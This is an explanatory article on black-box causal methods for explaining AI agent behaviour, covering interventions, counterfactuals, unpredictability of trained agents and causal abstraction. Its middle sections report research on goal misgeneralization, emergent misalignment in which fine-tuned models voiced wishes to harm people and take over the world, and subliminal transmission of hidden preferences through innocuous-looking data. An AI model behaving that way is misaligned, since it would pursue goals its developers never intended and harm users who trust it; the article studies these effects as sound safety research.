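# Black-box causal explanation of AI agent behaviour

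## What it means to explain an agent from the outside

Black-box causal explanation is a way to find out why an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves as it does without looking at its inner workings. An analyst changes the system's inputs, records its outputs, and uses the differences to support a short causal account in everyday terms. The method applies to agents, which are systems that take in observations and produce actions over a series of steps. Examples include a program that plays a video game from the picture on the screen and a language model that reads files and runs commands to finish a task.

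Watching an agent succeed is not enough to tell what it is pursuing. In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and the only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The trained agents reached the coin reliably. Someone who watched a thousand of these runs could say that the agent gets the coin, but not that it is pursuing the coin, because an agent that simply runs to the right would leave the same record. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

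More than one explanation still fit the behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of a level might be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall there, and on ordinary levels the two look the same. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, and the results favoured "move right". An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so they also worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them, though "ignores the coin" is a good approximation of what they did.

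### The causal vocabulary

A black box is a system that the analyst studies only through its inputs and outputs, whether or not its internals are available. The makers of the CoinRun agent could inspect its neural network, but they treated it as a black box when they moved the coin and watched what the agent did. A rollout is one complete run of an agent in its environment, such as one attempt at a CoinRun level.

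The remaining terms come from the statistics of cause and effect. A case small enough to calculate by hand will illustrate them. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a green apple at one end and a red apple at the other. The program that builds the corridor picks at random which end to light with a lamp, then always puts the green apple at the lit end. In every rollout the agent walks to the green apple. It may be following the colour or the light.

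The lamp is a possible confounder, which is a factor that influences two variables and so makes them vary together when neither causes the other. If the agent follows the light, the lamp determines both where the green apple lies and where the agent goes. The agent therefore goes to the green apple every time, although the apple has no effect on the agent.

A structural causal model puts this into equations, one for each variable, which state how the variable's direct causes and chance together produce it. Let X be the lit end, Y the end with the green apple and Z the end to which the agent walks. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write a three-variable model of this type as follows:

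```
X = f_X(U_X)
Y = f_Y(X, U_Y)
Z = f_Z(X, Y, U_Z)
```

Each f is a fixed rule and each U stands for chance. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives the general definition, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model has four parts: the outside variables U, the variables V whose values the model determines, the equations F, and a probability distribution over U. In the corridor, U_X is the random choice of an end and f_Y copies X. The rule f_Z is the agent's behaviour, which the analyst wants to learn.

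An intervention sets a variable by the analyst's own choice, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Carrying the green apple to the left end, whatever the lamp is doing, is an intervention on Y. The notation is do(Y = y), and its effect on the model is to replace one equation:

```
X = f_X(U_X)
Y = y
Z = f_Z(X, Y, U_Z)
```

Pearl calls this surgery. *Causality, mediation and time* describes it using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The intervention removes the arrow that points into the chosen variable and changes nothing else.

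Observing a value and setting it can therefore give different probabilities. The program puts the green apple under the light, so if we observe the apple on the left, the lamp must be lighting the left end, and P(X = left | Y = left) = 1. Moving the apple to the left ourselves doesn't affect the lamp. X keeps its original equation and probabilities, so P(X = left | do(Y = left)) = 1/2. Conditioning on Y = left only selects from runs that the program produced, while do(Y = left) can produce runs that the program would not have produced by itself, with the apple on the left and the light on the right.

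The analyst can use the same difference to distinguish the two possible agents, if they choose the right variable to set. The table gives the probability that each agent walks left.

| What the analyst does | Agent follows the green apple | Agent follows the light |
|---|---|---|
| Watches, and keeps the runs with the green apple on the left | 1 | 1 |
| Sets the lamp to the left, then lets the program place the apples | 1 | 1 |
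| Sets the green apple to the left, with the lamp still random | 1 | 1/2 |
| Takes a run in which lamp, apple and agent were all on the left, and replays it with the green apple on the right | 0 | 1 |

Setting the lamp is a real experiment, but it doesn't separate the agents, because the equation for Y still holds and the apple moves with the light. Setting the apple does separate them. If the analyst sets it in ten rollouts, an agent that follows the light has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up at the green apple every time.

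The replayed run in the table answers a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened in an observed case had one thing been different. Here the agent went left, and the question is whether it would have gone right had the green apple been on the right. The probability that it would have is written P(Z_{Y=right} = right | X = left, Y = left, Z = left), where the subscript marks the value that Z would take under the change. For an agent that follows the light, this probability is 0 because the lamp was on the left in that run. P(Z = right | do(Y = right)) instead averages over new runs with the lamp on either side, so it is 1/2 for the same agent. (In the general definition given by Déletang and colleagues, the sentence and the formula give the observed and imagined values opposite roles. Their worked example has them in the right order.) With a simulator, the analyst can rewind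 the run, keep the random seed that fixes every chance event, change one thing and let the agent continue.

Pearl and Dana Mackenzie arranged these queries as a ladder with the rungs "seeing", "doing" and "imagining", which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) sets out with the notation above. A longer record of observations is not enough to move up the ladder. According to *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, moving from seeing to doing requires either experimental evidence or, where there is none, a model of all the causal paths between the two variables, including common causes. Ecologists who work from past records have to rely on such a model, which is the harder option, but someone who studies a software agent can usually run the experiment.

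Language models fit the same scheme, with the prompt as the input. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a script containing a function randomNum, with two parameters named max and min. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 sampled answers, typically as 2 to 9. An automated investigator, itself a language model, then renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Karvonen and colleagues call such edits counterfactual. Strictly, they are interventions, because each new answer is sampled afresh and the comparison is between two error rates.

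### What the analyst is after

An investigation produces a sentence or two backed by a causal model. Déletang and colleagues give the example "the agent prefers green over red apples". Here the cause is the colour and the effect is the choice of apple, with no mention of neurons. "Prefers" is shorthand for a pattern of responses to interventions, and need not imply a wish or a feeling. Swapping the apples makes the agent turn round, but moving only the lamp does not.

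Such a claim uses high-level variables, which are features that a person can name and that group many detailed inputs or outputs. For example, "the green apple is on the left" covers every arrangement of pixels that shows a green apple there, and "walks left" covers many sequences of steps. A causal summary is a small causal model over such variables, offered as an explanation of what an agent does.

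Déletang and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving out the neurons. The method works for any agent architecture, and people can understand the resulting theories because people proposed them. The analyst can also choose the level of detail, with one general model for the agent's overall behaviour and finer ones for particular cases. However, two agents with quite different internals can get the same summary. A summary also covers only what the experiments tested, so the apple corridor experiments don't show what the agent will do with a green pear. Neither limitation is serious for an analyst who wants to predict what the agent will do in situations like the tested ones, but someone who wants to repair the network needs more than this method provides.

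Déletang and colleagues call their explanations "mechanistic", meaning that the explanations describe the causes and effects that govern behaviour. This can mislead present-day readers, because in current AI research the word more often refers to the circuitry inside a network.

### Inputs, internals and training

The question "Why did the agent run past the coin?" has several correct answers of different kinds. One, based on features of the input, is that the agent moves right wherever the coin is. The analyst tests this explanation by changing the level and observing what the agent does.

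An explanation by internal computation describes what happens inside the network between the picture and the action. Langosco and colleagues took a step towards this by examining two components of their agent separately. They found that the actor, which picks the actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

An explanation by training is that the coin was always at the end of the level, so no reward ever distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end. Retraining with the coin in other places tests this explanation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the new agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that reproduces the CoinRun result, reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for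 an agent to collect them anywhere.

None of these answers can replace the others. An analyst who knows that varied coins would have prevented the fault cannot predict from that what the existing agent will do on the next level, and a rule that predicts the existing agent perfectly may be no help in training a better one. Black-box causal explanation supplies the answer in terms of inputs. Karvonen and colleagues likewise use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not a claim about the internal computation or the training data. Knowing how an agent was trained can still suggest which inputs to vary, but even designers who know the architecture, the algorithm and the data generally cannot work out the behaviour from them.

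### Where the method comes from

Engineers studied sealed devices by their responses long before AI agents existed. Déletang and colleagues trace the practice to electronic circuit theory. They credit its first formal treatment to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and particularly to Norbert Wiener and W. Ross Ashby. Cyberneticists already stressed that the investigator has to manipulate the system.

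In the preface he added to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener defined a black box as a device that performs a definite operation on its input, but whose structure the investigator need not know. A white box is one whose builder chose the structure to produce a particular relation between input and output. Wiener fed the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, multiplied the black box's output by that of each white box, and averaged the products. Each average gives the weight of one white box in a sum that imitates the black box. Wiener noted that this imitation performs the same operation as the original, even though its internal structure "may be vastly different". As in the modern method, the experimenter supplies the input and the result is a match in behaviour. But Wiener's equivalent was a long mathematical series, not an explanation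 in plain words.

The formal tools for linking manipulations to statistical evidence came later. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* credits the do-operator to Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl in 1992, and Pearl developed the wider theory over the following decades. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind brought the two traditions together for AI safety in a 2021 report. They wrote that they had too often misread agents because they lacked a rigorous method, and they argued that AI systems should face causal tests as strict as those for new medical treatments.

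Their report demonstrates the approach with six small experiments on agents in a simulator. They suggest that language models such as GPT-3 would also be suitable subjects, though good hypotheses might be harder to find there, and they leave open whether the work could be automated. Five years later, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model propose the hypotheses and run the edits, for roughly $1 to $2 per investigation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the same procedure to another model, Qwen3.6-27B, with two sets of 2,000 user prompts.

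### The steps of an investigation

The simulator work and the language-model work follow much the same order, though analysts often have to return to an earlier step, most commonly because a failed prediction shows that they chose the wrong variables.

1. Explore the agent's behaviour in several settings and pick out something that needs explaining.
2. Choose a few high-level variables that describe the behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs.
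3. List the candidate causes, including any that merely accompany the one that looks obvious.
4. Write a causal model that states which variables are supposed to affect which.
5. Intervene on the candidate causes and run enough rollouts, or sample enough responses, to see how often the behaviour occurs under each setting.
6. Estimate the model's probabilities from those counts and use the model to answer the original question.
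7. Predict the results of experiments that nobody has yet run, then run them.
8. Look for the conditions under which the explanation fails, and state them along with it.

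## Why knowing how an agent was built does not tell you what it will do

Déletang and colleagues call the behaviour of a trained agent "generally intractable to predict", even for the designers who know its architecture, algorithm and training data.

The strength of the claim in this section's title depends on which of three other claims it is meant to deny. The first is that how an agent was built determines its behaviour. The second is that someone can compute that behaviour by running the agent. The third, and strongest, is that someone can predict the behaviour with less work than running the agent.

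For a software agent, determination holds almost by construction. Déletang and colleagues write the agent and its environment as four functions:

```
w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, ω)     state of the world
o_t = O(w_t, ω)                  what the agent observes
m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, ω)         the agent's memory
a_t = A(m_t, ω)                  what the agent does
```

Here t counts the steps and ω is the random seed. Fixing ω and the starting state fixes the whole rollout. Training is a program too, so the same holds for the process that produced M and A. But the recipe must then include not just the usual architecture, algorithm and data, but also the network's random starting values, the order of the training examples and even small irregularities in how the hardware does arithmetic.

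With enough resources, one can find out how an agent behaves by training it, putting it in the situation of interest and watching. This always works, but it gives the answer only after the agent has been built and has faced the situation, at least in simulation.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) formalizes the faster route for one type of question, how a model would behave after training on different data. Let w list the weight each training example receives, and let f(w) be a measurement of the resulting model. The goal is an explicit function f̂ that is fast to compute and satisfies f̂(w) ≈ f(w). When the model is a straight line fitted to points, a formula gives f(w) exactly. For most neural networks no such formula exists, and finding f(w) means training again. So the first two claims can be true of an agent while the third is false, and the third is often false for several separate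 reasons.

### Many policies fit the same training data

Training rewards an agent for what it does in the training situations, where many different policies usually do equally well. For example, in the corridor with the apples and the lamp, let x be the end with the green apple and y the lit end, with +1 for right and −1 for left. Suppose the agent computes a score a·x + b·y and walks right if the score is positive, and training adjusts a and b until the score equals x.

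In training the lamp always lights the green apple, so x = y, and every pair with a + b = 1 fits the training data perfectly. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the error. Because x and y are always equal, a and b change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. An agent that starts at a = 0.3, b = 0.1 ends at 0.6 and 0.4, while one that starts with those values swapped ends at 0.4 and 0.6. If the apple is then placed on the right and the lamp on the left, the first agent scores +0.2 and walks to the apple, while the second scores −0.2 and walks to the lamp. The training data favoured neither choice, so the agents behave differently only because of their random starting values.

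D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They contrast this with cases where a shortcut helps during training. For example, an image classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Any well-trained model would pick up that clue, so all of them would fail in the same way without the ink. Models from an underspecified procedure fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Ordinary test scores stayed level, but results on specially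 designed stress tests varied between copies in every application.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many network sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums and one that did badly. The team also made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies ended near 0% accuracy because they never learned to answer in the right format. The other group reached at least 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. With over 20% questions, all 80 copies reached about that level, and a model three times the size did so at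 10%. More data or a bigger model can therefore remove a particular split, but near the threshold, someone who knows the training recipe but not the seed can predict only the probability of each outcome.

An extremely small difference can make two training runs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and the same randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. This effect faded quickly as training went on, and networks that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, were orders of magnitude more stable.

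On broad measures, seeds often matter much less. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports highly consistent training dynamics across 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models give to each next word. Larger models diverged and then slowly converged again, while smaller models never reconverged. The seed matters more for specific behaviours. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which harmful requests 150 models refuse. These refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between copies that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data. Someone who knew only the data, and not the run,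 would have missed most of what distinguishes one model's pattern from another's.

### Agents learn procedures that run later

Training can teach an agent a way of learning instead of a fixed set of responses. For example, an agent might be trained in thousands of mazes, each with its exit in a new place. The policy that earns the most reward is to search for the exit, remember where it was, and go straight back to it. The trained weights then encode this search procedure but not the location of any particular exit. Déletang and colleagues cite research on "learning to learn", in which systems use their experience to form algorithms that shape perception, memory and action.

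In the four equations above, training fixes M and A but not the agent's memory, m_t, which depends on what the agent has observed since it was switched on. Even a designer who understood the weights completely would need the agent's history to predict what it will do next.

Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment by Afonin and colleagues (2025) in which harmful examples in the prompt led models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The rates were 2% to 17% for medical and security examples and zero for examples of insecure code. Inspecting the training data would not have shown which kind of example has this effect.

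### Narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to teach a model one task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They knew exactly what was in their dataset, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that they discovered the effect by accident. One network produces all of a model's answers, so an update that makes insecure code more likely can also change answers to questions that nobody had considered.

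The measured size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known result, a misalignment rate of about 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein's own study used 240 unfinished sentences and compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a control, the same model fine-tuned on secure code. Given a sentence about what to do after a betrayal, one control completed it with "end the friendship", while its insecure counterpart described a threat with a gun.

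They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where the insecure version scored 23.1 percentage points worse than before on deception. But of 12 open models, only two showed it with both random seeds, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it with only one seed, so a developer who tested a single fine-tuning run of one of those three could have seen the effect or not.

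The training data are only a rough guide to the outcome. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on unrelated prompts after narrow training on medicine, finance and sports. Training data need not be harmful to cause misalignment. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), models trained on unusual aesthetic tastes and on scatological preferences were misaligned in 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers, about as often as an earlier study had found after training on insecure code. The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content, the effect fell by 52.5% on average, and it fell in every model and dataset they tested.

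These findings make some researchers doubt that there is one robust phenomenon. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes at least part of the reported effect to quirks of the datasets and to the way people evaluate the models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that misalignment rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways. If small properties of the data and the measurement change the result, a description such as "fine-tuned on insecure code" leaves out much of what someone would need to predict the agent's behaviour.

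A related effect involves data in which a human reader can find nothing at all. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called it subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
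3. They fine-tune a "student" copy on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Nief and colleagues then examined when the preference carries over. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank controls how complex the correction can be. With wolves as the favourite, the model named a wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they updated all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. The rank-32 student named a wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% with no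 system prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact, which makes it less alarming as a way for traits to spread between models. This fragility also means that whether the model acquired the preference depended on a technical setting that most accounts of how a model was built would leave out.

### Small differences grow during a run

An agent's actions change what it sees next. In the equations, a_t enters the next state of the world, which determines the next observation and so the next memory and action. The loop is more direct for a language-model agent, because everything it writes becomes part of the text it reads before writing more. If an agent had a 1% chance of leaving its usual course at each step, only 37% of its runs would still be on that course after 100 steps.

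Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the consequences with 60,000 runs. They combined three language models with two scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools. Each combination attempted 500 software repair tasks ten times at each of two settings. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

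Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most likely word, but the results still varied because rounding and the way servers group requests introduce tiny differences. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar test of an agent that a company already uses to answer questions from its documentation. The agent ran ten times on each of 739 questions, and most differences between runs began when it planned what to look up.

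The overall rates in the software study were much steadier than the individual runs. One agent solved 63.5% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Someone who had already run that agent could forecast its next score quite well without knowing which strategy it would choose on a given task.

### What people can forecast

Prediction from the recipe also works best for averages. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to smaller training runs, that forecast how well a model will perform with more parameters, data and computing power. These laws work well for the loss, the model's average error in predicting text, and Zhao and colleagues accept that performance on most benchmarks also follows a smooth curve. They argue that the exceptions, where an ability seems to appear suddenly, reflect a change in the probability that a training run succeeds. A forecaster would then have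 to estimate both that probability and how good a successful run will be. Even with an exact forecast of the loss, we would not know whether an agent follows the apple or the lamp.

A second kind of forecast concerns changes to the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom start from a finished training run and calculate how the measurement f would respond to a slight change in the weight of each example. They then add up the responses:

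```
f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ_i (∂f/∂w_i)(w_i − 1)
```

Here 1 stands for the original dataset, with every example at full weight. To test the formula, they removed a random 1% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the real loss with the predicted loss. The two had a correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. For Gemma-2B, the existing methods did no better than guessing.

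This is a striking result, and it comes with conditions. The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it is most trustworthy close to the original dataset. It requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes, which many standard ones do not, although developers can often build a smooth version. The calculation also works back through every step of a run that has already taken place, so it does not save anyone the first training run. And it holds the seed fixed. If the seed can vary, the expected error splits into two parts:

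```
E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]
```

A better method can shrink the first part, but no method that uses only the data can remove the second part, which is the variation between seeds.

Other researchers try to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning from the model's internal activity before training. Li and colleagues averaged this activity over the training data and measured how far the activity for each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts drew the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The forecast requires no training, only running the texts through the existing model. However, it ranks prompts by risk without estimating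 the rate of malicious answers, and the correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts and for the best-performing layer of the network. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterward.

Chen and colleagues introduced a related tool, persona vectors, in 2025. Researchers compare a model's internal activity when it is told to be evil with its activity when it is told to be kind, and treat the difference as a direction that represents the trait. Chen and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning moves a model along such directions, which could account for emergent misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces the directions back to an early stage of pretraining and finds that they still steer the finished model. Li and colleagues dispute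 the explanation because models prompted to play an evil persona showed no link between distance along the direction and malice.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, went further and predicted rates. They averaged the model's internal activity over the new training data, added that average to its activity while it answered test questions, and used the resulting answers as the forecast. The datasets looked harmless but were designed to make the model favour a particular animal, place or politician. The shares of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the favourite were as follows.

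| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast for pandas took 449 seconds of computing, against 2,519 for the fine-tuning itself, and Wang and colleagues estimate that forecasts generally take about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning. Two of the forecasts are close, the one for Reagan has the right direction but badly underestimates the size, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of strengths for the added activity, and it is unclear how someone who had not yet trained the model would choose the strength. Still, neither a keyword search nor another language model reading the data detected any of the four preferences,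 so the method does recover something that inspecting the data misses.

### What "intractable" can mean

The evidence supports the claim that predicting an agent's behaviour from its recipe is intractable in a practical sense. Nobody has a general method that can do this for a new situation with much less computation than training the agent and running it. In computer science, "intractable" has a stricter meaning, that no efficient method can solve the problem, and such a claim calls for a proof or at least a well-tested conjecture. Déletang and colleagues offer neither, but their argument does not depend on one. The practical claim is about present methods and could become less true. It is also compatible with good forecasts of averages, of the effects of small changes to the data, and of which prompts carry the most risk.

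Once the agent exists, an analyst can easily predict what it will do in a particular situation by running it there, several times if chance is involved. It is still hard to say anything about what the agent will do in situations where nobody has run it, and no finite number of runs will cover them all.

Even a perfect simulator of the agent would not solve this problem. Suppose the analyst of the apple corridor had a simulator that correctly returned "left" or "right" for every picture of the corridor. If the pictures were only ten squares by ten, with two possible colours for each square, there would be about 10^30 of them, and the analyst would have no way to know which differences between them mattered. The sentence "It walks to the green apple" identifies the difference that matters, so a person who knows it can predict, without running anything, that moving the lamp will have no effect.

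Déletang and colleagues therefore use a simulator to produce rollouts and a separate program to hold the analyst's causal model and answer questions from it. The causal model will usually be less accurate than the simulator because it leaves out almost everything about the agent. Its value depends on whether the few variables it keeps are enough to predict the behaviour in question.

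## Choosing variables for a short causal model that still predicts

A model with three variables can predict one aspect of the behaviour of an agent with billions of parameters because most differences between situations do not affect that aspect. The parameters stay fixed after training, so they are part of the rule that connects inputs with outputs. Only things that vary from one rollout to the next need a variable.

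A useful summary has to reduce the number of values as well as the number of variables. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a causal model with one variable for the input and one for the output can represent everything that an AI model does. But for the apple corridor, the input variable would have about 10^30 values, one for each possible picture, and nobody could write down the rule that links them to the output.

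Geiger and colleagues show that any grouping of detailed variables into high-level ones combines three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. In the corridor, an analyst might ignore the colour of the walls, merge the agent's steps into a single route, and merge all routes that end at the left-hand end into the value "left". Each operation discards information, so the analyst needs a way to check that none of it mattered.

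### Intervening and summarising in either order

The theory of causal abstraction provides this check. It compares two causal models of the same system, a detailed one, L, and a short one, H. A function τ converts a detailed outcome into a high-level one, and a function ω converts a detailed intervention into a high-level one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call H an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

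```
τ( L under do(i) ) = H under do( ω(i) )
```

Intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. If chance plays a part, both orders must give the same probability distribution over results.

Suppose a picture has the green apple on the left and the lamp on the right. For the left side of the equation, the analyst runs the agent on this exact picture, records every step, and summarises the record as "walks left". For the right side, the analyst summarises the picture as "green apple on the left" and applies the rule "the agent walks to the green apple", which also gives "walks left". The summary is exact if the two sides agree for every picture in the set. An analyst with a black box does not know the equations of L, but can get their results by running the agent, and can therefore test the condition on as many pictures as time allows.

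Total blood cholesterol is an example of a summary variable that fails. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and tested this by assigning diets. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the conflict by the current consensus that one component, LDL, is harmful and the other, HDL, is protective. Two diets can raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects, so "raise total cholesterol" has no definite result, and no model with the total as its only cause can satisfy the equation. Keeping LDL and HDL as separate variables solves the problem.

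The equation only has to hold for the chosen interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes an election with 99 voters in three groups, where all members of a group respond to two advertisements in the same way. The detailed model has 102 variables, one for each vote, one for each advertisement and one for the number of votes in favour. The short model has six, because it replaces the 99 votes with three group totals and the overall count with the winner. It is exact as long as the only interventions are to run or withhold advertisements. Fixing one voter's vote has no clear counterpart in a model of group totals. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise note that their own examples of exact summaries would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

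A careless choice of ω can also make a bad summary pass. Rubenstein and colleagues describe two quantities that always cancel, so their sum is zero without any intervention. The equation still holds if ω pairs "do nothing" in the detailed model with "set the sum to zero" in the short one, although this confuses an observation with an experiment. They exclude such cases by requiring ω to preserve order, so that if one detailed intervention extends another, its counterpart in the short model must extend the other's counterpart. Beckers and Halpern still find this definition too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide real differences between the models. They therefore derive ω from τ. A detailed intervention then counts as "put the green apple on the left" only if τ maps the situations it leaves possible to exactly those with the green apple on the left in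 the short model.

### Allowing for error

Exact summaries of real systems are rare. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, maintain that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, and they measure the shortfall. Let d be a distance between high-level outcomes. In slightly simplified form, the error of H is the largest disagreement between the two sides of the equation:

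```
error = max over i of  d( τ(L under do(i)),  H under do(ω(i)) )
```

H is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if this error is at most α, and α = 0 is the exact case. The user has to choose d, because it expresses which mistakes matter. Someone who cares only about which apple the agent takes can choose a d that ignores errors about its route.

The maximum error is a strict measure, since one bizarre intervention can make a good summary score badly. Beckers and colleagues use the example of setting a room to 70°F. Someone could in principle do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the warmth evenly. They therefore also define an error that weights each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the high-level one. Geiger and colleagues likewise put a probability distribution over interventions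 and let the user choose how to combine the individual scores. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) applies a measure of this type to high-level models learned from data. It proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the bound on the error falls in proportion to the training loss.

An average depends on the weights, so an analyst who reports an average error also has to report the mix of situations behind it.

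### Grouping inputs by their effect

The abstraction condition tests a set of variables that somebody has already proposed. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed causal feature learning in 2015 to construct the variables from data. Their rule puts two detailed inputs x and x' into the same group if setting either one gives the same probabilities for the outcome Y:

```
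x ~ x'   if   P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x'))
```

Each group becomes one value of a high-level variable. For a corridor agent that always walks to the green apple, the rule divides the 10^30 pictures into two groups, those that send the agent left and those that send it right. The variable leaves out the lamp's position because changing it never moves a picture from one group to the other.

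Testing every input would be impossible, but the record of past behaviour can reduce the number of experiments needed. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, apart from rare coincidences, inputs with the same observed probabilities for Y also have the same effect on Y. An analyst can therefore group the recorded inputs by those probabilities, then run one experiment per group to see which groups to merge. The theorem does not cover inputs missing from the record, such as pictures with the lamp and the green apple at opposite ends.

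Chalupka and colleagues also applied the method to the Pacific climate. According to Beckers and colleagues, Chalupka's team started with maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature, assumed that wind affects temperature, and looked for a short model that links groups of wind maps to groups of temperature maps. One of the temperature groups corresponded to El Niño, which climate scientists conventionally define by the average temperature deviation in a rectangular region of the ocean. The short model was informative but only approximately correct.

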